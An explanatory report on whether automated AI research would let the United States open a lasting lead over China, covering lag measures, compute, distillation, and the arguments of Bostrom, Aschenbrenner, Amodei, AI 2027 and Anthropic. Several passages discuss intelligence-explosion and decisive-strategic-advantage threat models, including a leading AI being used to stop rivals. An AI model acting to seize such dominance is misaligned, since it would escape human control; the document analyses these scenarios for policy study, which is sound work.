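# Whether automated AI research would let the United States pull away from China in AI

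## What a lead in AI is, and what automating AI research would change

A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the end of 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. AI systems have begun to do some of the work of building new AI systems, especially the programming. Better AI may therefore speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research further. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post described the usual inference, that the first country or company to get such a loop running would secure a lead nobody could close. Sceptics reply that followers can copy cheaply, that the loop may be too weak to keep accelerating progress, or that wide use of AI matters more than owning the best model.

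### The companies and the two governments

Three companies run the leading American laboratories: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train very large models.

China's AI developers are technology giants and a handful of start-ups, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The giants are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The start-ups include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The giants have income from other businesses and are believed to hold large stocks of advanced chips from the American firm Nvidia, whereas the start-ups make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise funds, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit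 China's AI industry hard*. Most Chinese companies publish their best systems as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. This has made the models popular abroad but makes it hard to earn money from them. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in.

The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a contest. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Beijing has in effect blocked imports of one Nvidia chip that Washington had cleared for sale, to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Since 19 November 2026, they have also included licensing requirements meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing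 power in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

### Two measures of a lead

The frontier lead is the distance between the most capable models of one country or company and those of its nearest rival. People measure it as a time lag or a capability gap. The time lag is how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same level. The capability gap is how much more the leader's models can do than the follower's at the same moment.

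The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in capability, because the capability gap equals the time lag multiplied by the leader's average speed over those months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that places AI models and the tests they take on a single scale. A model's score is the level of ability that best predicts its results across all the tests, given how hard each test is. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, fitted trend lines to these scores and found OpenAI's models gaining 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's 25 (or 18.1, leaving out one estimated score). A follower exactly six months behind would trail by about 7 points if the leader moved at OpenAI's pace, and by 12.5 if it moved at Anthropic's 25-point pace.

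Another common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human labour) that a model can complete half the time. According to scaling01, the time horizon in software engineering doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a follower six months behind can manage ten-hour tasks, the leader can manage tasks of about 28 hours. If the horizon doubled only once a year, the same six-month lead would put the leader at about 14 hours.

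The leader's speed does change. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. It estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the index (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If that is right, a company six months behind Anthropic now trails it by almost twice as much in capability as it would have before.

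Which measure matters depends on the purpose. A government worried that a dangerous capability will spread wants to know the time lag, because that is how much warning it has before a second country gets the capability. A military planner asking what one side could do to the other this year needs to know the capability gap.

The lag between a leader and a follower in AI can be measured in two ways. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, while a forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most quoted figures are backward-looking, since forward-looking ones require a forecast. The two can differ a good deal. scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, about five months behind the American frontier, but projected that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos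 Preview, counting from that model's announcement in April.

The estimated lag between American and Chinese models also depends on how the models are dated. Analysts usually date them by public release, but American laboratories often use their strongest models internally for months beforehand, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the usual estimate. The adjustment is one analyst's judgement, but it matters more for this subject than for most because a laboratory can use an unreleased model for research.

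### What goes into a better model

Progress in AI draws on compute, algorithms, data and researchers. Compute is the computing power that AI chips supply. Companies use it to train models, run experiments, and run finished models (inference) for customers and their own staff. The training run that produces the final model uses a small part of this compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

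Algorithms are the methods a laboratory uses to design and train a model. Cunningham and colleagues measure the quality of algorithms by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By that measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

Researchers call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms gains roughly as much as one that doubles its training compute. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, though the estimates for efficiency range from 1.5 to 10 times, depending on scale and on what is counted. If efficiency has grown threefold, effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a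 year.

Capability rises much more slowly. The same paper's figures imply that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, so equal gains in capability require ever larger additions of compute. A country can therefore have far more chips without being many months ahead. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, by 80,000 Hours' figure, but Chinese models trail American ones by less than a year.

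Training data used to be mostly text from the internet, but developers have nearly exhausted that supply. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as hard mathematical problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. American firms devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The model's attempts serve as training data, so this data is partly a product of compute. A follower can also get such data from the leader by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

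Researchers come up with ideas and carry them out. China is less short of talent than of any other input. Judging by papers at the field's main conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work outside China.

It is harder to know how far one input can substitute for another. If a laboratory hired ten times as many researchers without buying more chips, most of them might end up waiting for machines to test their ideas on. Or they might design smaller, cleverer experiments and lose little. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this substitution from company data was inconclusive. This uncertainty is central to what follows, because automated AI research multiplies the researchers but at first leaves the number of chips unchanged.

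### Which parts of the research AI can do

AI researchers decide what to try, write the code, run the experiment and work out what the result means. Much of this work is repetitive, such as adjusting settings, launching thousands of tests and comparing what different versions of a model produce.

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*). Running experiments comes next, at least where a computer can score the result. One example is optimising a kernel, a small program that determines how efficiently a chip carries out a calculation. A test can show within minutes whether a new kernel is faster, and a faster kernel reduces the computing time needed for every later experiment. On such well-defined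 optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours.

Models' ability to analyse results is more mixed. Comparing scores is easy to automate, but the same models still fail most of the time at complex debugging, which requires finding out why something went wrong.

Choosing what to try, a skill researchers call "taste", is still the part of AI research that depends most on people. It is hard to automate partly because testing a new model design may require a large, expensive training run, so there are few inexpensive results to learn from. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described METR's conclusion in November 2026 in similar terms, saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI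 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

Partial automation can bring a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and that automated research improves only the first. Even if the cost of the first falls to zero, the total falls only by half and stays there until someone improves the second. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

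### The loop and its vocabulary

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human work. The term is used loosely, and Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI steadily raises the productivity of the laboratories. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes his wording in a collection of rival definitions. The prosaic version has started, but no laboratory has shown the maximalist one.

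A loop of this kind need not keep accelerating, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, although Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first such machine. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the growth rate rises by itself only if, with outside inputs such as staff and chips held constant, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. Even a laboratory that automated all of its research could fall below that threshold, and growth would then fade unless somebody added people or machines.

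A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates through better algorithms and data alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. This matters for the rivalry between the United States and China because software is the part of the feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, that would not have to wait for new chip factories and power stations.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. An older definition, proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano in 2018, is based on economic growth. It calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two measures can differ because a system may become superb at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at most other work. Takeoff speed depends partly on the delay between a better model and the faster research it makes possible. *Recursive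 Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as one of three quantities that govern the self-improvement loop. A six-month lag puts a follower half a turn behind if each turn of the loop takes a year, and six turns behind if each takes a month.

### The question in its exact form

Suppose the leader was gaining 14 points a year when it was at the follower's current level, and automated research has since raised its pace to 25. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, its time lag stays the same, because it is progressing as fast as the leader did from that level, but the capability gap widens. At 20 points a year, the time lag shrinks while the capability gap still widens. Both shrink only if the follower gains more than 25 points a year, and both grow if it gains fewer than 14.

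Some of the acceleration also reaches Chinese laboratories, because they have their own coding models and learn from whatever the leader releases. The dispute over the American lead is therefore about whether automated AI research would increase the time lag, the capability gap, both, or neither.

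## The argument that the leader pulls away

People who expect the leader to pull away argue that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, which take up most of its computing power. It therefore finds more improvements to its algorithms, which let it get more out of every chip. Once AI models design and run the experiments themselves, each improvement also produces better researchers, and the laboratory can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and from there into a durable lead.

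Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI research accelerates sharply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the possibility in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

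The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will do most of the work of AI research.
2. Each improvement in these systems will speed up the next.
3. The leader will reach this point first and will have more compute with which to exploit it.
4. Followers will not be able to copy the leader's improvements fast enough to keep pace.
5. The resulting gap will last, or the leader will be able to make it last.

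If improvements did not speed up later ones, automation would give the leader a single burst of progress, and the follower would get the same burst once its models were good enough. Premise 3 combines a head start with an advantage in chips. The head start gives the leader a period when only its research has sped up, and the extra chips let it run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas, even after both sides have automated their research. The argument needs premise 4 because a follower that could copy every improvement within weeks would speed up almost as much as the leader. It needs premise 5 because a gap can open and then close.

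### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the world completely, and he asked whether a single AI project could gain one. Katja Grace summarised his answer for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). She wrote that it depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one, which in Bostrom's historical examples ranged from a few months to a few years. That lead would grow with a faster takeoff and shrink as ideas spread.

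Bostrom also argued that a close second could still end up far behind. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability after eight months, again after four more, then after two, then after one. A rival follows the same path four months later. After eight months the leader is about half a doubling ahead. After fifteen months it is more than two doublings ahead, although the rival still trails by only four months. By then the leader's system might be capable enough to stop the rival from ever reaching the same level.

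Copying was already a weak point in the argument in 2014. One participant in Grace's reading group understood Bostrom to say that a rival with access to the leader's work would still need months to change its approach, and doubted this because a rival with the code could simply run it. Paul Christiano, in comments that Grace included in her post, objected that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

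Christiano's figure matters less when the contest is between two countries and the leader is the United States rather than a small group. The United States already has more chips and more capital for AI than China, so a far smaller gain in productivity could put it out of reach. But anyone who expects a lasting lead still has to explain, as Christiano demands, why AI would not spread as other technologies have.

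Bostrom's argument seemed to require a sudden leap by one project. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI arrived gradually, like an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version.

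### Aschenbrenner's race against theft

Aschenbrenner applied the argument to nations rather than projects. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027 and to become vastly superhuman roughly a year later. Billions of automated scientists would then turn to weapons research and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

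Aschenbrenner compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two armies were of similar size, but the coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that it might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could strike back. He added in a footnote that there would be only a short window before somebody had "irreversibly pulled away".

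In this version, the gap lasts because the leader can use it to stop the follower. The two countries' AI models might keep improving at the same rate, but the follower would no longer be free to act. That part of the argument is speculative. It assumes that AI research translates quickly into working weapons, and Aschenbrenner himself conceded that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could cause delays.

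He was also far from sure that the United States would keep its lead. By default, he expected Western laboratories to have better algorithms, which in a few years would help as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal these methods. He wrote that the essentials could be explained in an hour-long call, and that Chinese engineers already knew how to carry out large training runs. If China stole a finished automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking less care. He also doubted the American advantage in computing power, because he expected electricity to become the main constraint and China builds power stations much faster.

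### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei wrote his essay days after DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. American controls on chip exports looked futile if a Chinese start-up could catch up so cheaply.

Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of AI was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so a lower price was in line with the trend. He argued that several companies could match o1 at that moment because developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach reasoning. At such an early stage, raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brings huge gains. He expected catching up to become expensive once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions on this training.

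This argument for premise 4, that copying cannot keep pace, addresses only the cost of repeating the leader's training. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models.

He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, he argued, China and the United States would both have such AI, and China might use its industrial base to take a commanding lead. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

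Amodei then brought in recursive self-improvement, with many qualifications. He called it "unclear" whether the one-sided world would last, saw "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one, and concluded that the United States and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. His main argument for keeping chips from China does not depend on AI speeding up AI research.

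He also had a limited period in mind. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that the critical years would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and that Chinese chips would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. He thought a country with a two-year lead could use six months of it to make its systems safe and still be ahead.

### China in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a story, told almost month by month, about two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor DeepCent. OpenBrain builds models specifically to help with AI research. In early 2026, they make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The multiplier rises to three in January 2027 and to four that March, when coding is fully automated. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the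 rest to more compute, so quadrupling the speed of algorithmic progress alone makes overall progress about two and a half times as fast.

In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China has 12% of the world's AI compute, and its algorithms are falling further behind because its weaker models give its researchers less help. This feedback is supposed to widen the gap between the two countries. The Chinese government responds by merging its companies' research and concentrating their chips at one site. In February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, the model that is tripling the speed of OpenBrain's research, and DeepCent hurries to use it.

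AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China never catches up but stays only three to six months behind through 2028. It argues that algorithmic secrets leak too easily for a large gap in methods to open, because companies learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff and steal. China stays behind because, even after it pools most of its chips, its national project has less computing power than the leading American company.

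Someone can therefore expect a fast takeoff without expecting the time lag to grow. In the model, near-superintelligent AIs enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold, but a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the gain in speed to 25-fold. Three months of research would then achieve as much as six years at the old pace, so the follower could stay three months behind throughout and still have a vastly worse system than the leader. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts DeepCent more than six months behind, which it calls "a lifetime in the AI world".

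*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can show how the premises fit together but is not evidence for them. It says that its forecasts for the period after 2026 are substantially more uncertain, and that the improvement it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

By May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, was connecting chips to self-improvement much more directly. Anthropic rejects the suggestion that a shortage of chips will push Chinese laboratories to compensate with better algorithms. It argues that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the country with more chips will tend to make more algorithmic progress. Anthropic expects this link between chips and algorithmic progress to strengthen as models take over more of the research.

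The company describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China has nothing comparable to that year's best American systems until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may gain more from AI than the United States does because it adopts the technology faster.

AI speeds up AI research in both versions, but they differ in what Washington does about Chinese access to American chips and models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. They also use American models in their own research, so they can end up using an American company's automated researcher to compete with it. Anthropic thinks it "may be possible to lock in" the longer lead only if the United States and its allies close these channels.

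Anthropic describes the contest as a continuing struggle for advantage, not a race with a finish line, and writes that faster adoption could make up for a weaker model. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be longer than today's, but this is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, which uses the word "irreversibly".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells Claude in competition with Chinese models, and the policies it supports would restrict its rivals' access to chips, make it harder for them to train on Claude's answers and promote American AI abroad. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might be joining the handful of companies able to train frontier models, and that developers of strong models were Anthropic's main competitors. This doesn't make the company's reasoning wrong, but it gives no calculation for its range of 12 to 24 months, so the figure depends on the judgement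 of an interested party.

### Whether the gap would last

A large gap need not be a lasting one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examined the difference for the research organisation RAND, using a model of two competing economies. The model follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it. In simplified form, the rule for the quality gap is:

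change in quality gap = constant + (a × quality gap) + (b × deployment gap)

If *a* is positive, a lead in quality grows on its own, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If *a* is negative, for instance because knowledge spreads to the follower, the lead tends to shrink unless the other terms sustain it. The leader's wider use of AI can sustain the lead when experience with real users improves the technology. Economic gains from AI can also pay for more hardware, which allows wider use.

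Tobias Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up, while in others even a modest initial lead grew into extreme economic dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce lasting dominance, but reinvestment and learning from use could also produce it. The follower could delay or avoid dominance that came from gradual accumulation, but it could do little once an intelligence explosion was well under way.

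The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that companies can deploy it reliably. It shows that a lasting lead is possible under those conditions, but not how likely one is. The size of the lead also matters, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS. It argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy. If Chinese systems always remained nearly as good, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

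### Which premise carries the most weight

The five accounts differ most over copying:

| Premise | Bostrom | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | *AI 2027* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does most AI research | Tacit | Yes | Says only that AI can help | Yes | Expects AI to do more and more |
| 2. Each improvement speeds the next | Considers the case | Yes | Tacit | Yes, until returns diminish | Yes |
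| 3. The leader is first and has more compute | Discusses only the head start | First, but China may outbuild it | Yes, if export controls hold | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Copying cannot keep pace | Open | Not unless laboratories improve security | Says cheap catching up is temporary | No, secrets leak | Only if Washington closes the loopholes |
| 5. The gap lasts | Possible, through world domination | Yes, through military power | A possibility | Through 2028 | A lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible |

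Premise 2 matters most for the capability gap, because faster progress turns the same time lag into a larger gap. More compute helps the leader stay in front, as it does in *AI 2027* even after China steals Agent-2. But neither *AI 2027* nor Anthropic describes a time lag that keeps growing while copying continues.

The claim that the leader pulls away for good therefore depends most on premise 4, that followers cannot copy fast enough. Supporters of the claim also give less support for this premise than for any other, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both say that it does not hold at present. Automated research makes it harder to defend in one respect, because a country that copies an AI researcher also gets the engineers to improve it, which it would have to find for itself if it copied an ordinary product. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing OpenBrain's best model early in the scenario, when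 the model makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%.

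## The argument that a fast follower stays close

A fast follower is a developer that stays close behind the leader by copying what the leader has shown to work. Following takes fewer resources than leading because much of the leader's research fails, and a follower can go straight to the methods that worked. If this remains true when AI systems do the research, faster American progress would also give Chinese laboratories more to copy, and the time lag might not grow.

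Public debate about copying centres on distillation, but a follower has several other ways to gain from being behind. ChinaTalk calls them all "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider close behind another can keep the same pace with less effort because there is less wind resistance.

### What a follower can and cannot copy

The easiest thing for a follower to copy is the knowledge that an approach works. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, the people behind DeepSeek were still looking for a worthwhile project and considering ideas that included nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT persuaded DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that large language models were a good bet, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A rival's success shows a follower where to spend its money, but the follower still has to find a method and pay for the compute.

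Developers make part of their methods public through research papers and model cards, which describe what a new model can do and how the developer tested it. Chinese laboratories can adopt efficiency gains that American ones have already proven and so get more out of the same chips. American laboratories also adopt Chinese ideas, although in ChinaTalk's view American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. But publications usually leave out the training data and the many small decisions that a laboratory reached by trial and error, and a company that fears copying can stop publishing.

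Researchers who change employers take much of this unwritten knowledge with them, including which promising ideas failed. But they cannot take the chips, and few of them move from American laboratories to Chinese ones. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Pay is probably one reason, since early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. However, 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the leading researchers who studied in China stay there to work.

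Distillation copies skills directly by training the follower's model on a stronger model's outputs. In the original technique, the "student" model learns from the probabilities that the "teacher" assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models do not expose the full set of probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, so followers have to train on the text of the answers.

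That text is still valuable, especially for skills that American laboratories developed through reinforcement learning. A model may need many attempts to solve a hard problem, but a follower can train on the solution without repeating the search. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times. Matching a frontier model would take far more data.

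CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a follower can target particular skills by choosing its questions. It will not necessarily pick up skills it never asks about. Analysts disagree about whether a distilled copy must be worse than the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built through unauthorised distillation only appear to match the originals on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

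Even a perfect copy only brings the follower up to the model it copied. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, gave this as a reason when he banned his AI staff from distilling other companies' models in July 2026. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to "truly surpass" the leader that way. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

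Followers can also buy some of the leader's training material, including datasets and reinforcement learning environments. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises a task and receives a score. One example is a software project with tests that the finished code must pass. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets. According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same products more widely some months later, at far lower prices. A follower can save money by waiting, but it still needs chips to run the training.

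Theft could give a follower the most at once. Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the finished model without paying to train it. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and might not know how to build its successor without the leader's code and data. Stolen research secrets would help the thief build the successor, but the thief would have to pay to train it.

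Of the ways a follower can stay close, using the leader's models as research tools is the most closely tied to automated research. A Chinese laboratory with access to Claude or GPT can have it write experimental code and look for bugs. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count this help among the American sources of Chinese capability. It gives the follower extra research labour, but no extra chips to test the resulting ideas on. The help ends if the follower loses access, and it never includes models the leader keeps to itself. While access lasts, though, each better model an American company releases can also speed up Chinese research.

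### How many months drafting is worth

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not draft. It based its estimate of the current lag mainly on Epoch AI, which found an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. It based the contribution of drafting mainly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

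IFP started with the roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. This is consistent with the growth rates given earlier. If effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is 12 to 13 months behind.

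IFP then estimated, from limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that lead, or half. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving them four times as many chips. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months, and distillation makes up for two of them.

ChinaTalk added IFP's 6.5 months to the observed seven months. It suspects that drafting contributes somewhat more than 6.5 months, because IFP's figure leaves out the other channels.

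If compute explains a 13-month lead and distillation recovers half of it, the predicted lag is 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observed. But then papers, hiring, cheap training environments and theft would have contributed nothing, unless some other Chinese disadvantage happened to cancel out their effect. And if American companies' unreleased models put them another two months ahead, as ChinaTalk believes, the real lag is eight or nine months and the prediction is too low.

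Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. His figure may not be independent, since ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* describes his centre as an affiliate of IFP.

Some researchers think these estimates give distillation too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a very good start in learning to reason. But it argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, which would not slow substantially without them. Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models because of it.

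ByteDance offers a rare but rough test of how much distillation matters. Zhang acknowledged that giving it up was causing the company to fall behind. This suggests that the effect is large enough for a well-funded laboratory to notice, but he did not say how many months the company had lost, and this is a single case in which other problems could have contributed.

### The falling cost of catching up

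As Amodei argued, any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, which helps followers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, the requirement halves every two to three months.

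To get these figures, MIRI's researcher took a series of scores on an index of AI capability. For each score, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how quickly the compute needed was falling. The median rate across these lines gives the 16-fold figure, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold.

Suppose a follower has only a sixteenth of the compute that the leader used for a particular model, and never gets more. If the compute needed to match that model falls 16-fold a year, the follower can match it after 12 months. At 60-fold a year it needs about eight months, and at threefold a year about two and a half years. By then the leader will have built better models, so the follower can match older models with much less compute and still be behind.

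The estimate is very uncertain. In the full version of the post, the rates for individual scores range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some of the trend lines are based on only two models. One critic argued that two models built with unusually large amounts of compute were distorting the result. Without them, the researcher got 16- to 44-fold. Other objections remain. Newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, and models that reason at length shift some of the compute from training to use. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a true figure between twofold and 200-fold.

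Other estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, including Amodei's, of about three- or fourfold a year. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The standard threefold figure comes from models built between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate includes later stages of training and any help from distillation, so adding IFP's 6.5 months to it would count that help twice.

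Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this kind almost tenfold. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement. That would help followers, because they can get good data from the leader's models without discovering a new algorithm.

### Where the gap settles

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published a model of how countries catch up with the best available technology. They assumed that a country that is further behind improves faster, because it has more to copy. Adding the follower's own research gives a simple equation for AI:

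change in gap per year = v − u − (c × gap)

Here *v* is the leader's speed, *u* is the speed that the follower could manage through its own research, and *c* is the share of the gap that copying closes each year. The gap widens until copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower research. It therefore settles at:

gap = (v − u) / c

If one unit is a year of progress at the leader's recent pace, dividing the gap by *v* gives the time lag in years. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

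| Case | v | u | c | Gap, in years of progress at the recent pace | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before research speeds up | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| The leader's research triples in speed | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 months |
| Both sides' research triples in speed | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Both triple, but copying works half as well | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 months |

If automation triples the speed of research on both sides, the follower remains six months behind, but those six months contain three times as much progress. The time lag grows if automation speeds up the leader more than the follower or if copying becomes harder. It could also shrink, because AI engineers might make followers better at copying. If *c* tripled along with *v* and *u*, the follower would end up two months behind.

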